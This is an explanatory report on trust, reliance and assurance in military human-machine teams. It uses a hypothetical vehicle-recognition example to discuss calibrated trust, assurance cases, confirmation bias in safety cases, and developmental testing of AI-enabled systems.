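# Trust and assurance in military human-machine teams

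## What it means to trust a military human-machine team

A military human-machine team is one or more people and an automated or AI-enabled system that depend on each other to do a military task. Examples include a warship's crew and the computer that tracks aircraft for them, a pilot and the uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, and a staff officer and the software that proposes targets. Armed forces hope to combine the speed and endurance of machines with human judgement about context. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a US military ambition to treat intelligent machines as partners to their operators as well as tools. Someone has to establish separately whether a particular team deserves confidence.

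Checking the machine and training the people is not enough, because a team can fail even when the machine works and the crew is trained. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

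Pairing people with AI can also go wrong in calmer settings. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, since a pair can outperform the unaided person and still do worse than the unaided AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains mathematically how such losses arise. If a person weighed the AI's evidence perfectly against her own, the pair would be at least as accurate as either member. People weigh it imperfectly, and more so when the two sets of evidence overlap. For example, when an operator and software look at the same blurred photograph, the software's agreement adds little, but the operator may count it as a second opinion. The pair, the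 person alone or the AI alone can be the most accurate option, depending on how capable the AI is and how much the evidence overlaps.

Some researchers object to calling a human and a machine a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns in the same article that people who treat robots as peers may expect them to bear responsibility. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sort 53 papers on human-AI teams into groups. In the largest group, of 18 studies, an AI advises one person, who makes the final decision and could do the whole task unaided. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why the AI in such a pair is more than a tool.

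The answer to this objection is that the word "team" describes interdependence and does not imply that machines are like humans. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an AI system can be a team member if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the others. A contributor to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human-factors specialists, compares machine teammates to animals and adds that the label does not put the machine in control. Interdependence is also what matters for assurance, because a team's performance does not break down into individual performances, as the National Academies note. The objection is still a useful caution. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type of team to another, so an experiment in which a person and an AI share the lead in a video game may be a poor guide to software that advises a targeting officer.

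### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In a hypothetical advisory team, software searches aerial imagery and flags possible military vehicles, and an operator confirms or rejects each flag. Three things are easy to confuse: how the operator regards the software, what she does with its flags, and how good the flags are.

The standard account of how these relate dates from 2004, when Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, tried to explain why people so often rely on automation wrongly. Their cases included pilots who failed to intervene while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who refused automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See separated an attitude from a behaviour. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Reliance is what the person does: accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring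 the machine's output. (Strictly, Lee and See call trust an attitude and place willingness one step later, as an intention. For practical purposes the line that counts is the one between either of these and behaviour.)

Many factors besides trust affect whether an operator relies on the software. An operator may trust it but lack the time to use it, or distrust it but accept its flags because four hundred images are waiting. Lee and See report that operators who are confident in their own skill and rate the automation poorly tend towards manual control. A count of accepted flags therefore measures reliance. Measuring trust requires other methods, which belong with the testing of operators and machine together. Researchers also blur the distinction. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies of trust calibration and studies of appropriate reliance measure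 largely the same thing, such as how often users follow the AI.

Trustworthiness is how far the system in fact deserves that dependence, for a stated task and stated conditions. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation, breaks it into three requirements:

1. When people employ the system correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
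2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

The last requirement means that an assessment of the machine must also consider its operator. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that kind of monitoring, so the car is untrustworthy however well its software drives the rest of the time. The same reasoning applies to vehicle-recognition software whose rare errors only an alert and suspicious operator would catch.

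Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual performance in the situation at hand. An operator whose trust matches only the system's overall record can make results worse. Suppose the software raises 100 flags and 80 are real military vehicles. An operator who has heard that it is right 80% of the time accepts 80 flags, but picks them no better than chance. On average, she confirms 64 real vehicles and 16 false ones, and rejects 16 real vehicles and 4 false ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, whereas accepting every flag would have given 80. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it distinguishes finely between levels of capability, and high specificity when it attaches to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the whole system. An operator with both would know, for example, that flags in open desert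 are nearly always right and flags under tree cover are often wrong.

The source of the trust also matters. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a research tradition in which trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts good software because the screen looks impressive will trust it just as much when the software gets worse. Target recognition carries this risk. Lee and See cite an experiment in which more realistic imagery raised people's trust in automated target cues and their reliance on them. They give three better grounds for trust: what the automation has achieved so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose).

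"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (Lee and See, 2004) advises designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. It adds that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one, if operators can understand the simpler system well enough to know when to doubt it.

### The four combinations

Each time the machine produces an output, the output is either sound or faulty, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. This gives four possible outcomes for the vehicle-recognition team.

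| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is sound** | Appropriate reliance: a real military vehicle, confirmed | Under-reliance: a real military vehicle, dismissed |
| **Output is faulty** | Over-reliance: a farm tractor, confirmed as military | Appropriate rejection: a farm tractor, dismissed |

Over-reliance means accepting output that the operator should have rejected, and automation bias is the tendency that produces it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that the operator should have used, as the Vincennes crew did on the account above. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides over-reliance into errors of commission and errors of omission. People commit an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, as crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system have done, and an error of omission when they fail to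 act because the automation raised no alert. In the imagery example, the error of omission was that nobody looked for the column of tanks the software had missed. A test that records only the operator's response to flags cannot detect errors of omission.

To avoid both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, people must be able to tell the two apart and act on the difference. Pushing them towards more trust, or less, only swaps one error for the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) puts this ability at the centre of its definition. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can fail to show whether people have it. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. They responded appropriately in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the AI's overall advice,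 and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The richer displays did not help them distinguish right advice from wrong, so the gain presumably came from accepting more advice of both kinds.

There is little military evidence, so the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues has some importance. In 2025, 236 cadets had a few seconds to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In 516 trials with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to classify the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 (3.9%) and rejected correct advice in 229 (44.4%). The rates for civilians of similar age and education were 9.0% and 45.1%.

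These percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the particular error could not occur. Among trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are higher, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The figure for rejected advice is probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 as trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 AI-advised trials in total. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly all of them, including many in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

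The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance looks more robust, although they also changed their answers less often in general, which might reflect stubbornness as much as discernment. It is more encouraging that they switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still under test (4.6%). Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. At least some future officers therefore act on evidence about testing.

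### Whose confidence is at stake

Operators are only one of the groups that need confidence in a system. Tate's main complaint is that people use "trust" as if it were one thing, and so lose track of whose confidence they mean and what would justify it. His example is a 2020 paper in which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued that testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to give it a task. Tate replies that the commander and the operator have different needs, and that data alone will not meet the operator's.

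Operators see individual outputs, often with the raw picture beside them, but they rarely see the system's whole record and may never learn about the vehicles it missed. They need to know when to accept a flag and when to check it. Tate argues that interface design, training and familiarity matter for this judgment, along with test results.

The institution consists of the commanders, services and procurement bodies that decide whether to field, fund and keep using the system. Its officials can compare test reports and incident records across many units, but they are not present when an operator confirms a particular flag. Their confidence has to rest on evidence that covers the intended use and is strong enough for the risk.

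Citizens and their representatives see less than either. They rely on news reports and official statements, and much of the underlying data is secret. Public confidence is the belief that the armed forces use such systems competently, lawfully and accountably, but technical test results alone can hardly show that the use is lawful or accountable. Legislators differ somewhat from other citizens because they approve funding, so in Tate's scheme the US Congress needs a justification for it. The public may also find things persuasive that have little value as evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators, though passengers might well have taken it into account.

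One party's confidence does not transfer to the others. Operators may switch off software that did extremely well in their service's tests, or grow fond of software that no authority has good grounds to permit. Tate concludes that no important kind of trust can be "built in" at the design stage. The Konaev study, which found that US defence research leans towards that approach, concludes more mildly that engineering features such as transparency and reliability are necessary but insufficient. Both conclusions leave work for people other than engineers after the engineers have finished.

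### From test data to permission

Several activities take place between finishing a machine and putting a team into service. People often use the names of these activities interchangeably, but each produces something different.

Testers run the vehicle-recognition software, with operators, on imagery whose contents they already know, and record how often each of the four combinations occurs. Evaluators judge these data against criteria set beforehand, such as a limit on the share of false flags that operators confirm, and make a finding about performance under the test conditions. In the US Department of Defense, for example, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether systems are effective and suitable.

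Assurance means establishing justified confidence that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Developers and reviewers make an explicit argument, called an assurance case, that connects the evidence to that use. Tate regards test and evaluation as the activity that supplies this evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on who must be confident and what could go wrong, so a safety release for a test range requires a different assurance case from use in the field.

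Certification is a formal finding by a competent authority that a system meets a defined standard. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that certifying a weapon system before awarding a contract would give the military and Congress a shared factual basis for knowing where the system is trustworthy and where it will probably fail. Authorisation is an accountable official's decision to let a system be developed further or used, and to accept the remaining risk. The two need not cover the same uses. The vehicle-recognition software might hold a valid certificate for desert imagery while a commander refuses to use it over forest. In an emergency, an official might authorise it over forest anyway, but this would provide no new information about how it performs there.

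In 2021, Tate compared the situation to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. He wrote that, for the foreseeable future, the choice is between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and accepting the limits of what the available evidence can support.

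## Stating what must be shown before anyone relies on the team

Before anyone can judge whether test results are good enough, someone has to say what the team must do, where it must do it and how well. An assurance case starts from that statement and works towards the evidence. Its authors take seven steps:

1. Describe the mission and the operating envelope.
2. Divide tasks and authority between person and machine.
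3. List the ways the pair can fail.
4. Turn each serious failure into a claim.
5. Choose evidence for each claim.
6. Write the argument that links the evidence to the claim.
7. Record what remains unknown and who accepts it.

Authors usually work through the steps more than once, because a failure found at step 3 may require a different division of tasks at step 2. They should begin while the design can still change. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which reports pilot applications of an assurance framework, found that early assurance catches problems when they are easier to correct.

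### The mission and the operating envelope

In the vehicle-recognition example, suppose a commander wants to know where to send a reconnaissance drone next. The aerial images contain 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. The software flags 90 of the vehicles and 90 of the other 900 objects.

| | Military vehicles | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
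| **Not flagged** | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 900 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, even though half of its flags are wrong. The proportion of wrong flags also depends on how common military vehicles are where the team works. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were military vehicles, the same software would flag about 9 of them and 99 other objects, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

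The operating envelope must therefore include how common military vehicles are, as well as the terrain, light, camera and altitude. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires projects to define the operating context and explain it to operators and to the officials who own the risk. Projects must also limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. If a project buys a civilian product, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for.

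Project teams also have to consider how well the existing method performs. If analysts working alone find 85 of the 100 vehicles, a human-machine team that finds 80 needs some other advantage, such as speed.

### Dividing tasks and authority

National policies describe the human role in general terms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, the US requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the UK "appropriate human oversight". A designer cannot tell from either phrase who does what. The Ministry of Defence therefore also requires an analysis of which functions people perform and which AI performs, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them.

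In the example, the software is allowed to flag objects but not to hide them, and only the operator sees its flags. The operator judges the flags and may also mark vehicles the software missed. The commander decides what to do about a confirmed vehicle. Someone must also have the authority to switch the software off and to change its flagging threshold, which sets the balance between missed vehicles and false flags.

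An operator's power to reject a flag is of little use if she has only three seconds to decide or nothing to check the flag against. *Human-In-The-Loop*, from the British AI-security research laboratory LASR, calls this kind of human oversight a "sticking plaster" for AI security in defence. The Ministry of Defence suggests that where AI advises an operator, the project should identify her other sources of information. Here she has only the photograph the software has already examined. A second image from another angle would let her check the flag more independently.

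### Finding the ways the pair can fail

Safety engineers have established methods for finding equipment faults, and human-factors specialists have established methods for finding confusing displays and excessive workload. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) adds a method for failures that arise between person and machine. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project. The paper presents the method as an addition to human-factors and system-safety engineering, not a replacement for either.

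The analyst first draws an activity diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each lane follows a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She then marks every arrow that crosses between the lanes, because at each crossing one party observes something the other has done. She checks each crossing against a general list of failure types and rewrites the relevant ones to describe the particular system. Finally, she traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

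The general list comes from questions about both parties. For the person, the analyst asks whether she intends to use the output as the designer meant, or whether she might misuse, abuse or neglect it. For the machine there are six questions, which might give these answers in the vehicle-recognition example:

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The software flags a tractor or passes over a tank |
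| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs form a pattern? | Most false flags are farm machinery |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | A second pass over an image produces different flags |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a great deal? | A slightly longer shadow removes a flag |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | Doubtful and near-certain flags look alike on the screen |
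| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the envelope? | At dusk the software suddenly flags almost nothing |

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic system, in which an AI recommends a landing order and a controller accepts it or follows his own plan. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. They trace this failure forward to its possible effects, which are that he may learn to ignore the AI or may accept recommendations without understanding them. They also trace it back to two possible causes, data at the edge of the operating envelope and a landing order that changes with every small change in the input. Their suggested remedies include a warning near the edge of the envelope, training for the controller, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance.

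Missed vehicles are harder to find this way, because the machine sends the operator no message about them. The analyst has to treat the absence of a flag as an output and ask how the operator will interpret it. The designer may have meant the flags only to draw attention to certain objects, but if the operator assumes an unflagged area is empty, the 10 missed vehicles will also be left off the commander's map.

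The method is promising, but its only support so far is one hypothetical illustration. Larwood and colleagues do not compare the failures it reveals with those older methods would have found, and they leave the tracing largely to the analyst's judgement. A project still needs a conventional hazard analysis, which the Ministry of Defence requires for AI. It must also report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

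### Turning failures into claims

There will probably be too many failures to argue about one by one, so the authors rank them by severity and probability. They turn each serious failure into a claim by reversing it and adding limits. For example, "The operator confirms a false flag" becomes "operators at the planned workload confirm at most 10% of false flags". A claim with a number in it is worth testing because a test could show that it is false.

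These claims support a top claim about the whole team. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the US Department of Defense's AI office, propose a standard top claim for the department. It states that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. They want a single argument to bring together safety, security, performance, law and ethics, which separate offices now review. Security testers, for instance, may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither would then notice that a specially designed pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

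Their process has three phases. To prepare for assurance, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They also write the claims and decide what evidence will count and how reviewers will accept it. To establish assurance, they assess the system, correct problems, check the corrections and repeat this until the reviewers accept the case for the top claim. To maintain assurance, they monitor the system in use, control changes to it and reassess it.

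Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to set acceptable levels of performance or risk, choose a method of risk assessment and assign roles. They acknowledge that practical use will need more detail. Their standard top claim also depends heavily on the words "defined scope". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim specify the software versions, tasks, operating conditions, division of authority and criteria for acceptable risk.

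Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but count a system as "assured" once the relevant people are confident enough and have accepted the case. A system could therefore count as assured because people accepted a bad case. Tate's definition is safer on this point because it requires the authorities' confidence to be justified.

Existing procurement rules may not fill these gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the department's procedure for buying software and found that controls for AI often exist in principle but do not consistently appear in the guidance that programmes follow. In its scenario of a targeting AI, success depended on controls that the core documents did not yet fully include.

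### A small assurance case

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends the safety researcher Tim Kelly's procedure for writing the argument. Writers state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it and state the assumptions behind that strategy. They then break the claim into smaller ones and repeat the procedure until they can support each claim directly with evidence. Every link in the argument needs what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant, a reason why this evidence supports this claim. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies a similar method to an AI model of UK airspace, recommends writing assumptions down so that outsiders can assess them.

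The top claim for the vehicle-recognition team might be: "Over open desert in daylight, with the specified camera and software version, and where about one object in ten is a military vehicle, the team confirms at least 75 of every 100 military vehicles and at most 12 of every 900 other objects. This is good enough for deciding where to send a reconnaissance drone." The claim does not cover choosing targets. A first draft of the case, with invented evidence, might look like this.

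| Sub-claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| 1. The software flags at least 85% of military vehicles and at most 12% of other objects. | A test on 1,000 objects that the developers had kept out of training, with results of 90% and 10% |
| 2. Operators at the planned workload confirm at least 90% of correct flags and at most 10% of false ones. | A qualifying exam without the software, in which operators recognised 95% of military vehicles and mistook 5% of other objects for them |
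| 3. The team stops using the software outside the envelope. | A trial with images taken at dusk, over woodland and with another camera |
| 4. Commanders do not treat unflagged ground as clear. | Observation of commanders and their staff during an exercise |

The limits in the first two sub-claims fit the top claim. If the software flags 85 of 100 military vehicles and the operator confirms 90% of those flags, the team confirms 76.5 on average. If the software wrongly flags 108 of 900 other objects and the operator confirms 10% of them, the team passes on 10.8. (Whether a test on 1,000 objects is large enough to establish the software's error rates is a matter of sample size.)

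The argument for sub-claim 2 is that operators mistake 5% of non-military objects for military vehicles, so they will wrongly confirm 5% of the 90 false flags. That is four or five objects, well below the limit of 12. The argument is weak because it relies on an unstated assumption that false flags are no harder to judge than other non-military objects. They are probably harder, because the software flags the tractors and lorries that look most like military vehicles, and the operator judges them from the same picture.

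An error rate of 5% means 45 mistakes among 900 objects. If all 45 were among the 90 objects that the software gets wrong, operators would confirm half of the false flags. The exam result is compatible with 45 wrong confirmations as well as with four or five. It also doesn't measure how a flag on the screen influences an operator's judgement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence in this way, without considering whether the items depend on each other.

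Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge. It leaves open whether sub-claim 2 is true, but breaks the link between the claim and its evidence. (A rebuttal, by contrast, offers evidence that a claim is false.) He lists five ways to deal with a challenge:

- show that the challenge is invalid
- change the system or the argument
- add an argument for having confidence in the doubtful element
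- set a requirement for how people operate the system
- monitor for the problem in use

In this case, whoever is making the argument should replace the exam with a test of operators judging real flags at the planned workload. The test should be realistic because, as Tate notes, some AI systems for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection rates in clinical practice.

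### What remains unknown and who accepts it

Some doubts will remain, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until the people writing it have either refuted each doubt or accepted it as residual. For the vehicle-recognition team, the list of residual doubts might include how the team handles decoys, which nobody has tested, and how operators perform late in a long shift. The list should also name the changes that would reopen the case, such as a new camera or retrained software.

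A plain list of doubts, each with the name of the person who accepts it, is more useful to the official who has to decide than a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. Some researchers want to calculate such a figure, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any technique for doing so would give trustworthy results in practice.

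The Ministry of Defence chooses that official according to the ethical risk that remains when controls are working as intended. A critical risk goes to the department's Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A major risk needs department-wide oversight, and a minor one can stay within the responsible organisation. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major British defence organisation has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

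### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Someone who sets out to show that a team is acceptable will usually find something to support that view. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases, the older form of assurance case that deals only with safety, for this reason. The best-known military example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

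The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, described its faults in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturers took four years to produce the safety case without involving any of the personnel or engineers at the aircraft's home base. He said they left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. In his report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

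Engineers disagree about how far confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is peculiar to safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why civil aviation's assessors did not suffer from it too. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the same list, knew companies that presented identical arguments to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias.

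These replies draw on personal experience, but they fairly point out that the alternatives may be biased too. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also compare safety cases with the alternatives. Although they work on safety cases themselves, they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible and the evidence that safety cases improve safety poor. They add that engineers lack good evidence for most other safety activities as well.

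Independent review is the usual remedy. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the normal arrangement, in which the developer reviews its own case and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave observed that audits tended to examine how a safety case was written and neglect its substance. According to another participant in the 2014 discussion, Leveson has suggested that regulators can adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence to them.

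Good reviewers may also be hard to get. One expert interviewed for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* could not imagine any of their former employers agreeing to outside assurance. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* reports limits on both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them in British defence and security.

Deliberately searching for defeating evidence counters the bias more directly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in the case. For example, unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes could defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Hawkins wants developers to look for such challenges each time they break a claim into smaller ones, without waiting for a final review. In his example, an insulin pump's hazard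 log lists three hazards. The developers search for others and find that the pump's materials could cause allergic reactions, as earlier pumps had, so they write a new claim to cover this hazard.

The same people may do the searching, which weakens this remedy. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. Authors can also fill a case with trivial objections they know how to answer. Gohar and colleagues propose recording 16 things about defeaters, including who raised them, why the authors dismissed any of them and what risk remains. They have tried the format on two case studies but have not yet studied how users work with it. The format should help reviewers spot a poor search, but it cannot identify objections that nobody thought of.

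Neither remedy has strong experimental support, and the Nimrod case suggests that a nominal reviewer adds little. The reviewer should therefore search separately for defeaters and choose some of the test images. The people writing the safety case should commit to their limits before seeing any results. Haddon-Cave, who still considers safety cases invaluable, recommended renaming them "risk cases" and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. In the vehicle-recognition example, an operator who had spent a week with the software could have told the writers that the false flags were the hard ones.

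## Testing the machine and deciding how many trials are enough

In the draft assurance case, the claim that the software flags at least 85% of military vehicles and at most 12% of other objects was based on a single test. The software flagged 90% of 100 vehicles and 10% of 900 other objects. Both results are within the limits, but luck could explain the vehicle result. Software that misses 15% of vehicles on average would miss ten or fewer out of 100 in about one test in ten. Software that flags 12% of other objects on average would flag 10% or fewer of the 900 in only about one test in thirty. Testing 160 vehicles, with the same share of misses, would have reduced the one-in-ten chance to below one in twenty.

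Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check that the machine meets its requirements. Two US Department of Defense guidebooks describe how to do it. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) concentrates on machine learning. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. The second guidebook excludes decision aids, so the vehicle-recognition software belongs under the first, but many of the methods suit both kinds of system. Both guidebooks are advisory. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the department needed to update its binding policies to support its modernisation efforts.

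The Department of Defense concludes in its AI guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Aircraft testers can measure performance at chosen speeds and heights and infer what happens in between. They know from physics where to expect abrupt changes, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for machine learning, and a small change in the input can alter the output sharply almost anywhere in the operating envelope. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) add that evaluators will have to judge performance beyond the conditions they tested, which will change what tests cost and how long they take.

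### Test images the developers have not used

Machine-learning software can do well on its training images by memorising their peculiarities. Developers therefore divide their images before training starts. They train the software on one part, compare versions on another, and save a third, typically 10% to 30% of the total, for the final test. The Department of Defense suggests that an outside test organisation may hold a further set. This is sensible because developers who repeatedly test and correct the software on the same images gradually fit it to them.

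Images should be divided between the training and test sets by flight, not individually. A drone takes many nearly identical pictures of the same lorry, and if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by memorising the training pictures.

Good results on held-back images show that the software has learned something general about images of that kind, but not that the collection resembles the place where the team will work. If every image comes from one desert in one summer, the held-back images do too. Testers also have to check for wrong labels and unbalanced contents. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that have none because its training set contained too many. A collection with a tank in most of its pictures could similarly lead a model to report tanks that aren't there.

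Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic images. These help only if they share the relevant patterns with real images, and usually nobody knows in advance which patterns the software will use. Testers should at least report results on real and synthetic images separately.

### From one component to a live range

The Department of Defense advises testing autonomous systems in stages, starting with small parts, such as a target detector and its camera, then combined components, and finally the complete machine. Test methods that cover many conditions do so by simplifying them, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

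In a component test, the software processes thousands of images by itself. Testers measure recall, the share of vehicles it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the example, recall was 90% and precision was 50%. The measure has to suit the mission. The AI guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose developers are paid for a high rate of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

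Testers should also check where errors occur. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. A map of its errors showed that most of the missed and incorrect detections lay near the edges of the picture. A single score would have hidden this pattern, which suggests flying the drone so that the ground of interest crosses the middle of the picture. Testers can also alter images slightly, by blurring them or changing the brightness, and count how many detections change.

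An integration test runs the software at normal speed on the processor it will use in flight, connected to the real camera and data link. It shows how late or damaged video affects the software, which component tests cannot. A flag that arrives two seconds late may mark empty road, even if the detection was correct for that image.

Some faults can be found only by examining how the parts of a system control one another. The autonomy guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team prepared to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the project had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team analysed how commands and feedback passed between the people, the software and the aircraft. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between person and machine. Forty-nine changes to the flight-test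 procedures followed.

Testers can reduce the danger of the first flights by putting the software in a substitute aircraft. The guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to a small drone, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the intended aircraft. Substitutes are cheaper and often better instrumented, but they may handle differently from the intended aircraft. Testers can also fly a real aircraft against simulated threats.

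Live trials on a closed range are more realistic than simulation and can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. But the test team chooses where the vehicles stand and when the drone flies, so even a live trial may be easier than a campaign. If live results contradict the simulation, the guidebook advises testers to correct the models and rerun the simulated tests. Trials with representative operators are conducted separately.

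### Decoys and jamming

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a machine's weaknesses. To test the vehicle-recognition software against such an enemy, testers might park inflatable tanks in the open, put camouflage nets over real ones, and jam the drone's satellite navigation and data link. Testing against attacks through computer networks has its own procedures, set out in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which the department published under its other name, the Department of War.

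A program can do some of the searching. It runs a simulated scenario, measures how close the software came to failing, makes the scenario harder, and repeats until the software fails. The Department of Defense recommends such searches because the worst failures may occur under conditions that fall between those an ordinary test plan covers. It notes that the available tools all need an accredited simulation, one that an authority has approved for the purpose.

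A search of this kind can prove that a weakness exists in the simulated world, but not that no others remain, since the real enemy may think of something the testers did not. It also cannot show how often the software will fail in use, because a result such as 40 failures in 100 scenarios depends on how intensively the program searched for failures.

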